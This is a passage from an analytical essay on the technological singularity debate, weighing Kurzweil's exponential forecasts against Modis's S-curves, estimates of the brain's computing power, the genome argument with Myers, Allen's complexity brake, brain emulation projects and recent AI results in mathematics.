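Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, an answer to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but said that its effect on the world changes. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 to 20,000 computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the internet later went from 10 million to 20 million, everyone noticed. The reply is sensible, but it redefines the knee of the curve as the point where growth noticeably affects society, and locating that point requires knowing what people can do with a given amount of computing.

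An exponential also never reaches infinity, which the historian Michael Bess overlooks in an otherwise useful objection. Kurzweil claims that the twentieth century's achievements amount to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that people would make the same amount of progress again in fourteen years and then again in seven. In *Appendix L*, Bess continues the halving to 3.5 years, 1.75 years and so on. After fifteen rounds, about 27 years out, humanity would go through a twentieth century's worth of change in roughly eight hours, which he calls absurd.

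Exponential growth does not imply the absurd result of infinite progress by a fixed date. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil estimated, successive blocks of twenty years' progress, measured at the starting rate, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second block takes about half as long as the first, but the later times shrink more and more slowly, and the sequence has no end date. Kurzweil's own figures of fourteen and seven years for the first two blocks fit either this pattern or repeated halving. A curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date is a hyperbola, and Kurzweil's milestone chart has that shape.

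### How good are the fits?

Modis was well placed to criticise the milestone chart because he had compiled the data, using fourteen lists of important events in the history of the universe. In 2006 he described how weak those lists were. One had come without dates, so he added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only one dated list, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period from the big bang to the present. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, which was Modis's average of thirteen of the others, then cited all fifteen as independent sources and gave no estimate of the uncertainties.

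Modis also objected to Kurzweil's use of R², a statistic that is close to 1 when points lie close to a fitted curve. He noted that a steep line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly. He is right that a high R² does little to identify the curve, though his example is a little unfair, since a least-squares fit to steep data would not produce a flat line. An exponential fitted to years 0 to 7 of the logistic curve in the table above has an R² of 0.9998 on a logarithmic scale, but it will be wrong by a factor of two within the next three or four years.

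*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) applied a different statistic, chi-square, to the gross domestic product of the United States, which Kurzweil had charted as an exponential. The exponential had a chi-square of 3,250 and an S-curve had 1,112, where lower is better, and Modis concluded that American growth would slow progressively from 2013. The comparison favours the S-curve because an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling. The S-curve therefore has one more number to adjust and can never fit worse. A threefold improvement is still considerable, and it suggests that the growth rate had gradually fallen. It is much weaker evidence that GDP has a ceiling, let alone that GDP was then about halfway to it.

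Modis's review has a weakness of another kind. He admits that he got fed up with Kurzweil's book around page 150 and stopped reading.

### Milestones and memory

Modis had used the same milestones to argue for the opposite conclusion. He combined 302 events into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and he assumed that all 28 were equally important, so a shorter gap means a larger change. He then fitted two curves to the results.

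| Next milestones | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential fit predicts a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. This is possible because Modis's exponential counts by milestone instead of by year. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many gaps fit into a finite time.

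Both curves fit the past about equally well, except for the last point, which the exponential overestimates. Modis therefore proposed to judge them by what happened next. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reports that none of the five milestones the exponential predicted by 2021 had appeared, since nothing in the previous 25 years compared with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Modis made a prediction and later checked it, which most writers in this debate have not done. But he also decides what counts as a milestone. Someone who counts the AI systems of the 2020s as the 29th milestone would date it about a decade later than the exponential predicts and a decade earlier than his S-curve does.

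The historian Andrey Korotayev (2018) refitted the milestones in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* and found that their frequency follows a hyperbola. The number of milestones per year is about 2 / (2029 − t), where t is the calendar year, with an R² of 0.999. The formula gives one milestone per century around 1829, one per millennium around the year 29, and one per ten thousand years around 18,000 BC. Kurzweil had therefore misdescribed his own chart, since the fitted curve has a true mathematical singularity in 2029. Korotayev reads that date as a turning point after which change will slow down, and does not expect anything infinite to happen then.

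A simpler explanation of the hyperbola is that people remember recent events in more detail. Modis raised this himself in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone will have heard of Facebook in a thousand years. He wrote that if events lose importance as they recede into the past, that alone could explain why milestones crowd near the present.

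A list of notable events can suggest acceleration where there was none if it favours recent events. Suppose that notable events happen at a constant rate, but that an event ten times as old is a tenth as likely to make the list. The list will then contain about as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and about as many again from 10,000 to 100,000 years ago. The gaps between listed events will therefore shrink in proportion to their distance from the present.

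Modis's list follows this pattern. Counting back from 2000, it has three milestones in each of the periods from 100 to 1,000 years ago, 1,000 to 10,000, and 10,000 to 100,000. The next five tenfold steps, which go back ten billion years, contain four, two, three, three and three. His method also encouraged this evenness, because he sorted the events into time periods that get longer with age. For example, the "origin of life on Earth" shares a milestone with the formation of the solar system, while the steam engine and the aeroplane get one each.

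Real acceleration could produce the same pattern, and some of it is surely real, since technology changed more between 1800 and 2000 than between 800 and 1000 by almost any measure. But the chart cannot separate real acceleration from fading memory. Fading memory would have led a chronicler in 1500 with the same habits to find a singularity near 1500. It also explains why a curve covering more than ten billion years shoots up within a few decades of when it was drawn, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

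Counting different events can even produce the opposite trend. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* mentions the physicist Jonathan Huebner, whom it calls as kooky as Kurzweil. Huebner concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

Kurzweil conceded to Kelly in 2006 that nobody may extend the milestone chart into the future, and that it is meant only to show past acceleration. If memory can explain the chart, it does not firmly establish even past acceleration, and the argument for 2045 has to rest on technologies that people can measure.

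### Choosing what to measure

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit his curves. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that adding more points makes the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculator from 1901 had better price-performance than a computer from 2001.

This answers a charge about the choice of machines but not one about the choice of technologies. Computing, data storage, communications and DNA sequencing have all improved roughly exponentially for decades, and people who ignored this made bad forecasts. Kurzweil's best example is the human genome project. Early critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speed of the time, but researchers finished it slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. By contrast, passengers fly no faster now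 than they did in the early jets, and the speed record for a crewed jet dates from 1976.

Kurzweil granted that transport was "resting at the top of an S-curve", and suggested that this was because communication technology now met many of the needs that people used to travel for. This is partly right, since video calls have replaced some business trips. But the same explanation could be given for any technology that stops improving, so no stagnation could count against the law. It also doesn't explain why travel hasn't improved exponentially for people who still have to cross an ocean.

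Kurzweil has described the scope of his law of accelerating returns differently in different arguments. In 2001 he wrote that it "applies to all of technology". The Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised a talk in which he said that information technology doubles every 12 to 15 months and "is encompassing everything". In 2012, when Modis cited slowing trends in GDP, population and nuclear power, Kurzweil answered that these were not information technologies and had "nothing to do with my thesis". There is good evidence for the law as applied to information technology, but it would transform medicine, manufacturing and the rest of life on the same schedule only if it applied to them too.

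Productivity, the value an economy produces per hour of work, gives a rough check on the broad version because it reflects every technology in proportion to its economic importance. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares US productivity growth over two 35-year periods: 112% between 1950 and 1984, and 73% between 1985 and 2019. Productivity statistics miss a good deal, such as free online services, but if technology as a whole were accelerating exponentially, they ought to show some acceleration rather than this slowdown.

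### Kurzweil's answer to the S-curve

Modis's central argument is that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, so every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. In a comment printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil replied that he had never denied this and had made "the exact same point" in his own book. He argued that any one technology follows an S-curve, but growth in price-performance continues from one technology to the next. He said transistor counts and numbers of internet users were the wrong measures, since the number of people doing anything is bound to level off. The right measure, he argued, was calculations per second per dollar, which had shown no slowdown in over a century. From the physics of computation, he estimated that it could still improve by a factor of trillions.

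He also objected that Modis had ignored software. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 of the speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. However, this is only one benchmark, and it may have been chosen because it is striking.

Kurzweil is right that a succession of S-curves can produce an exponential, a point Modis sometimes overlooks, but this happens only under demanding conditions. If a new technology arrives every ten years and each has a ceiling a thousand times higher than the last, performance doubles about once a year on average. If each new technology instead adds the same fixed amount, growth is linear, and if the next one arrives twenty years late, there is a plateau. The earlier curves don't guarantee that a successor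 exists or that it will arrive on time.

Modis adds that a series of S-curves usually forms a larger S-curve, with lulls between the steps. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four bursts over three centuries, and the building of Italian railways, which came in three bursts. Kurzweil dismisses the point as irrelevant. It is relevant, but two examples do not establish a general rule, and the number of stable elements is finite, which may not be true of ideas for computers.

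Kurzweil's forecast has turned out partly right on his own measure. His 2001 formula gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second per thousand dollars for 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that the actual figure, in data Kurzweil later published himself, was about a hundred times lower. Starting from the value his formula gives for 2000, performance per dollar still rose about 40,000-fold by 2023, doubling roughly every eighteen months. In 2001 Kurzweil had it doubling every year and speeding up. Growth therefore continued exponentially, but not at the double-exponential rate he forecast.

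### The same test for Modis

Modis also used S-curves to forecast, with at least one clear success. In the late 1980s, when some forecasts of AIDS deaths in the United States were catastrophic, he fitted an S-curve to the data up to 1988. The curve projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths by the late 1990s. Data for the following years stayed close to his curve, and the share then fell as treatments improved.

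Modis underestimated how far internet use would grow in the United States. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, put use at 68% of the population in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% elsewhere, and said the boom years were over. In the 2012 chapter he wrote that American use had already reached its ceiling of 72%, and that use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33% in ten years. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that American use is now around 92% and still rising. They add that Modis had presented the 2005 forecast as tentative.

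An S-curve was a sensible choice here, since no more than 100% of a population can go online. Modis also had many years of data, but he still put the ceiling about 20 percentage points too low because he mistook a pause in growth for its end. He could not have known from the data that people who had no use for a desktop computer would soon want a smartphone.

He had also written that internet use might rise again if a new S-curve began after a decade or so of slow growth. Kurzweil similarly says that a new technology will revive growth when a trend has flattened. By adding enough S-curves, either man can explain any outcome after the event. Fisher and Severini make a related complaint, that a logistic model of long-run history "assumes what it tries to explain".

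Modis's figures for world population show that fitting an S-curve to past growth is, by itself, little guide to where growth will level off. He got a ceiling of about 9 billion people when he fitted the curve to the twentieth century, but 1,750 billion, give or take 75%, when he fitted it to the period since the time of Christ. The ceilings differ by a factor of almost 200 because he chose different starting dates. He regarded the larger figure as closer to fiction than to science, but would not rule it out.

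The larger figure also undermines his main argument against the singularity. Modis holds that a growth process cannot seriously affect society before it reaches about 10% of its ceiling, just as a seedling below that share of its full size may still be eaten by rabbits. He adds that an S-curve departs visibly from an exponential at about 13% of its ceiling, where the two differ by 15%. A trend that already matters and still looks exponential must then be between 10% and 13% of its ceiling, so it can grow further by a factor of only seven to ten. But if the ceiling for population were 1,750 billion, humanity would have covered the planet with farms and cities before reaching even half of one per cent of that ceiling. The 10% rule is based on an analogy with trees, and there is no evidence that it applies to computers.

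*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fitted a sum of S-curves to yearly counts of well-known AI systems and AI papers up to 2023. It concluded that the current wave of AI was moving fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there was a fundamental breakthrough. However, the counts measure research activity rather than the capability of AI systems. The supposed peak also comes just after the last data point, so the fit has little information about what follows. Finally, the forecast excludes fundamental breakthroughs, which are what people who expect a singularity are predicting.

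### What a curve can establish without a cause

Two earlier extrapolations reached infinity by the mid-2020s. Fisher and Severini recount that the American historian Henry Adams, writing in the 1900s, saw that coal extraction kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the Austrian scientist Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population, which matched past data very closely and gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

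Von Foerster's curve fit the historical data about as well as any curve does, but its forecast failed because the cause of the growth changed. For most of history, a society that could feed more people soon had more people. In the twentieth century, families in richer countries chose to have fewer children, mainly because, by Modis's account, rising living standards gave people things they would rather do. No one could have predicted this from the earlier population figures alone, but a demographer who asked why people had children might have foreseen it.

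A growth curve is useful even without an explanation of what causes the growth. If a quantity has grown by a steady percentage for a long time, that is a good reason to reject a forecast that assumes it will suddenly stop growing. Extending the curve is often the best forecast available over a period that is short compared with the length of the record, provided that the forecaster gives a range of error. But a curve cannot be used to estimate how far away the ceiling is, for the reason shown in the worked example. Nor does a curve for one quantity, such as computer prices, give information about another, such as medical progress.

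Kurzweil accepts part of this. He told Kelly that one can safely extend even a straight line on a logarithmic chart only after making sure that the technologies to continue it are available "and will not saturate". That amounts to asking for a causal account, which he tried to give for computing by listing three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes and other candidates. Engineers can criticize such a list on ordinary technical grounds, and it is stronger evidence than any number of milestones. His trillionfold margin is weaker evidence because it shows what physics permits, and engineers may stop well short of that.

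A cause can also make growth faster than the old curve, which is what the intelligence-explosion school expects once AI systems design better AI.

Vinge, who also commented on Modis's chapter, thought that both men were arguing about the wrong thing. He saw the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which doesn't require infinite growth. He wrote that the critical question is what level of computation and software is enough to produce it, and whether progress will get that far. Progress would bring about his singularity once it passed that level, whether it followed an exponential or an S-curve. Nobody can read the level off a chart of computer prices, because it depends on what intelligence requires.

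## Can human intelligence be reduced to computing power?

Predicting the date of human-level AI from a chart of computer prices requires an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kurzweil both made such estimates and concluded that a cheap computer would match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. Critics usually answer that a mind is more than a computer, but the dispute involves three independent claims: that minds are computations, that the supply of computing power determines when machines match human intelligence, and that machines can match what people achieve by thinking.

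### From the retina to a number

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec compared the switching operations in a brain with those in a computer circuit and estimated that the brain performed about 10¹² operations per second, while the computers available to AI researchers performed about 10⁶.

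In the 1980s he found a better method, using the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is one of the few parts of the nervous system whose job an engineer can describe. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, counted a million output fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so the retina does the work of

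10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that a hundred trillion connections compute at once and estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which is 200 per connection. In his 2005 book, he estimates that a model reproducing what each brain region does would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that one also simulating the finer workings inside each neuron would need 10¹⁹. According to a timeline of his forecasts in the German magazine Computerwoche, a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020, and computers would simulate an entire human brain in 2025.

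| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations | 10¹² | In about ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec, 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | About 2030, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Function of each brain region | 10¹⁶ | 2020, for $1,000 |
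| Kurzweil, 2005 | Finer workings of each neuron | 10¹⁹ | No date in the timeline |

Moravec assumed that a vision program does the same job as the retina, and that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. He admitted that this extrapolation was risky, and his own revision shows it, since switching from neuron counts to volume multiplied his estimate by ten. Kurzweil assumed that each connection performs a fixed number of simple calculations and that a good model can ignore most of the chemistry around it, but nobody has established which details of a neuron matter for thought.

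Exponential growth makes such errors less serious than they look. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, an estimate that is ten times too low moves the date by only five years. But the estimates in the table span a factor of ten million, which corresponds to a difference of about 35 years in the date.

By 2023 a thousand dollars bought roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second, according to the figures in *Halfway to the Singularity*. Moravec counted instructions and Kurzweil counted calculations, so the comparison is rough, but on Moravec's estimate an ordinary computer had matched the brain's computing power a few years early. At the same rate of improvement, it would do so around 2033 on Kurzweil's lower estimate and around 2048 on his higher one. No thousand-dollar computer could do a person's thinking in 2023, so either Moravec's estimate was too low or hardware alone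 was not enough.

Moravec expected intelligent software to follow fairly quickly once the hardware was powerful enough. He wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers' computers do. He had some evidence from robotics, where computers stayed at about a million instructions per second for decades. When they reached 100 million in the mid-1990s, robots began to drive long distances at speed. Kurzweil was more cautious on this point. In 2005 he called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and said that the software of intelligence was even more critical. He expected to develop that software by reverse-engineering the brain, so he needed to show that the brain was simple enough.

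### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

Kurzweil's best-known argument that the brain is simple caused a quarrel in August 2010. The human genome has three billion base pairs, and each can be one of four letters, or two bits, which makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. He estimated that removing repetition would leave about 50 million bytes, and that about half of those described the brain. At 25 bytes per line, that is about a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terence Sejnowski reportedly agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a human brain.

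The biologist P. Z. Myers called this nonsense. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he wrote that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and rules about when cells should use them, not a design for the brain. The brain forms as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about twelve bytes. Biologists found out what RHEB does only by experiment, because its effects depend on several other proteins and on the state of the cell. Deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating all of development.

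Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome. He had used the genome's size to argue against people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also corrected the date, saying he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. Finally, he pointed to repetition in the brain's structure. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, contains a module of four types of neuron repeated about ten billion times, and the cortex has a more complicated module repeated about a billion times.

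Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied by analogy that counting the transistors in a processor does not show how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it. He accepted that the cortex is built from similar elements but said that each large neuron is as individual as a snowflake and that a model made of identical copies would not work.

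Kurzweil has the stronger argument on the narrow question of information. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi. The digits look complicated, but the code describes them completely for anyone with a computer to run it. Similarly, a fertilised egg can grow into something far more intricate than its DNA without anyone adding a longer design. Myers's processor comparison concerns information added later. Kurzweil's 2005 book had already allowed for this, estimating that an adult brain holds about a billion times as much information as the genome, most of it from experience.

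Kurzweil's step from bytes to lines of code is the problem. The code for pi is short because the computer can already add and divide, and a genome is short because a living cell can already fold proteins, move them about and respond to its neighbours. Software for an ordinary computer would have to include all that chemistry or find a way around it, and Kurzweil's calculation does not show that the way around would take little code. The figure of 50 million bytes is doubtful too. Lossless compression shrinks human DNA by only about a fifth, so the figure depends on a biological claim, accepted by many geneticists, that most of the genome is irrelevant.

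A short program may also be hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of 25 million bytes, and that number has about 60 million digits. We could know that one of them would work and still have almost no idea how long the search would take.

Later work in AI partly supports both men. A programmer can now write a working language model in a few hundred lines of code. Nearly all the information in the model is stored in billions of numbers that training adjusts, much as Kurzweil thought most of an adult's knowledge comes from outside the genome. So a learning mechanism can be compact. But researchers took decades to work out how to write that code, and they did not do it by studying DNA.

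Myers also complained in 2010 that nobody could predict how a protein folds from its sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020. But Myers had made the safer prediction that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence, and none could.

His criticism of the dates was stronger. Kurzweil had not said how much neuroscientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning it, so "exponential" growth in that knowledge had no baseline. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) adds that reverse-engineering the "basic functions" of the brain is such a vague goal that anyone could claim to have achieved it at any time.

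### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that knowledge of the brain would not grow exponentially. In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that scientists who go deeper into a natural system need ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution and environment have refined each circuit of the brain individually. The closer neuroscientists look, the more variation they find, so understanding gets harder as it advances, an effect Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake.

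The brake supports a larger argument, which AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out step by step. Human-level AI requires software, which people could get by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045, because understanding of the brain was advancing too slowly, a duplicate would require much of the same understanding, and the brake applied to AI research too.

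In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. He then made a better argument from the genome than his earlier one. He argued that the genome is too small to hold separate instructions for trillions of connections, so evolution cannot have designed each circuit individually, and most of the brain must follow a few general patterns. He added that an engineer does not have to model every structure in every cell of a pancreas to recreate what it does.

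This is a fair answer to the claim about evolution, but Allen and Greaves had also mentioned the environment, and experience can make circuits differ in ways that the genome doesn't specify. The comparison with the pancreas is less convincing. Doctors know that a pancreas has to regulate blood sugar and supply digestive enzymes, so they know which details an artificial one can leave out, but nobody yet knows which details of the cortex can be left out.

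Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, which would be another way round the brake. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument, and their objection applies to every plan to scan a brain. As Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported at the time, they warned that the task was more complicated than enthusiasts thought. They gave the example that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the modeller also needs to know how the parts work together.

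AI Impacts judged that Allen had not offered enough evidence for anyone to say whether progress would be too slow. Without some measure of how far brain science has come and how far it must go, nobody can derive a date from the claims that progress is slow and the goal is far away. Myers makes the same complaint against Kurzweil, and it applies equally to Kurzweil's critics. The complexity brake may also stop slowing progress at some point. Kling thought that it operates in cancer research and macroeconomics too, but one of his readers objected that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it.

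### Brain emulation as a test

Brain emulation means building a computer model that copies the structure of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain does. It is an unusually direct test of whether the mind can be reduced to computing power, because a complete scan and a fast enough computer should produce an intelligent system even if no one knows how intelligence works.

When Myers attacked Kurzweil in 2010, a reader responded by citing Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne who led the Blue Brain Project, which was modelling a small piece of rat cortex. At a TED conference in July 2009, Markram had said that building a human brain was not impossible and that his team could do it in ten years. Unlike most forecasts in this field, this one came from a specialist with a laboratory, and it soon had funding. In 2013 the European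 Union launched the Human Brain Project. Markram was its leading figure, and its most famous aim was to simulate a human brain.

Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the Human Brain Project's direction and management in 2014. Markram lost his executive role in the leadership change that followed, and the work shifted towards tools for other researchers. When the project ended in September 2023, after ten years and about €600 million, it had produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, a shared research platform called EBRAINS, and computers whose chips imitate networks of neurons. It had also developed models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. It had not simulated a human brain. The Blue Brain Project's main result, in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons from rat cortex. A human brain has roughly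 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

Markram's forecast failed completely, though the project's tools were useful and it deserves some credit for giving up an unrealistic aim. A lack of computing power was only part of the reason, as work on a much smaller animal shows. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. A phone could simulate 302 neurons, but modellers have still not reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour. This is chiefly because the map leaves out how strong each connection is, how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how chemicals that spread between cells change both.

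Emulation has progressed since the Human Brain Project ended. In 2024 an international team published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Other researchers turned the diagram into a very simple model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that a fly uses in feeding and grooming. Allen and Greaves would not have expected a wiring diagram and a crude rule to do so well. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body and showed it walking, grooming and feeding, although separate software controlled the detailed leg movements.

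Mammals are much further off. In April 2025 a group of laboratories published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million connections. A human brain has 1.5 million times that volume, by Moravec's figure. In November 2025 researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about ten million neurons of mouse cortex, but they had to estimate most of the wiring because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The simulation shows how much neural activity a large computer can model, but it does not reproduce the mind of any mouse.

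Kurzweil's timeline was wrong to have computers simulating an entire human brain by 2025, and the sceptics of emulation were right about the schedule. The failure is weaker evidence on whether a brain could run on a computer at all, because a model with most of its measurements missing should be expected to fail even if the mind is a computation.

### Mathematics without a copy of the brain

AI researchers meanwhile took the route of building a capable system from scratch, which Allen had also considered unlikely. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November 2026 AI proved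 the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

These systems are neural networks, not copies of a brain. Their units borrow a rough idea of the neuron from the 1940s, and the systems learned from text, worked problems and rewards for correct answers. This is awkward both for critics who argued that human-level results would have to wait for an understanding of human cognition and for Kurzweil, whose 2005 book called the human brain "the most compelling scenario for mastering the software of intelligence".

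The results also test an objection that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began making in the 1960s, that AI researchers habitually mistook early successes for partial progress towards their goal. He later called this the first-step fallacy, a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes his definition of it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared it to crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards a moon landing. Hubert Dreyfus thought researchers kept overlooking the obstacle of common sense.

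Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997; Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system; and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Deep Blue's method, searching through huge numbers of chess moves, led to very little outside games, and Watson's successors disappointed. GPT-3 turned out to be a real step, since the systems that now prove theorems descend from models like it. In 2021 all three were described as first steps, so a reader could not have told from that phrase alone which one would lead further.

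Dreyfus had therefore identified a bad inference, but a bad inference can still have a true conclusion. When a goal is too distant to judge directly, forecasters need evidence about progress towards it, such as whether one method keeps working as the problems get harder. This happened in mathematics, where the same broad family of methods produced the Olympiad result and, only sixteen months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In other areas the inference remains as weak as Dreyfus said it was, because a system that can prove a theorem may still be unable to run a kitchen.

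Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished two schools among early AI researchers. The symbolic school, which they described as the heir of the reductionist tradition in philosophy, treated minds and computers as systems that manipulate symbols, and wrote rules for them in logic. The other school used statistics and networks that learn, and saw its work as an idealised, holistic form of neuroscience. The learning school eventually succeeded, which partly vindicates Hubert Dreyfus's attack on hand-written rules, even though machines went on to do things he doubted they could.

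### Did computing power set the date?

McCarthy was wrong to think that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. Modern neural networks would have been useless on a machine that performed a million operations per second, and Moravec was right that the shortage was severe. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) repeated Vinge's point that a dog would not learn chess by thinking faster. But he also observed that recent advances in speech and image recognition had come largely from more data and bigger networks, both of which need more processing power.

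The date on which a thousand dollars buys one brain's worth of computing has turned out to matter little. Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem. Companies bought enormous numbers of expensive machines instead of waiting for cheap ones to match a brain, as Moravec had hoped governments would when he imagined an Apollo programme for AI in 1974.

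Methods mattered at least as much as computing power. Moravec and Kurzweil assumed that hardware would improve while software stayed roughly as efficient as the brain. In practice, researchers found better algorithms, which can do the same job with far less computing. Conversely, in the case of the worm, nearly unlimited computing power per neuron has not made up for missing knowledge. A forecaster who knows the price of computing can rule out some dates as too early, but needs to know about methods, data and spending to say when a particular ability will arrive.

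### Klainerman on theorems and concepts

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of that year's Fields Medal, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expected it to produce new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician known for work on the stability of black holes, accepts that AI can now solve famous problems, but he called Tsimerman's prediction irresponsible. He made the criticism in an essay that October, shortly after OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts at once.

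Klainerman's main point is that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots alone solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by connecting each equation with the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have practically forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has shown it can do what Abel did but has not shown it can do what Galois did. He considers the Navier–Stokes solution a good example because the flows it constructs are extremely complicated and probably unstable, and reveal little about real fluids.

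Solving a problem is different from choosing which question to ask, and this limits what anyone can infer from a list of solved problems. A famous open problem is unusually well suited to a machine because people have already posed the question and developed most of the relevant concepts, and a proof is either valid or not. There is no such check on the choice of what to ask next.

Klainerman goes further and expects people to supply the new ideas for the foreseeable future. One of his reasons is that AI systems optimise goals that people set for them. He asks what loss function, meaning the measure of error that training reduces, could lead a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. But natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, and human brains that could invent calculus came about as a by-product. A process can therefore produce an inventor of concepts without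 optimising for invention. Klainerman's argument leaves open whether present training methods will do so.

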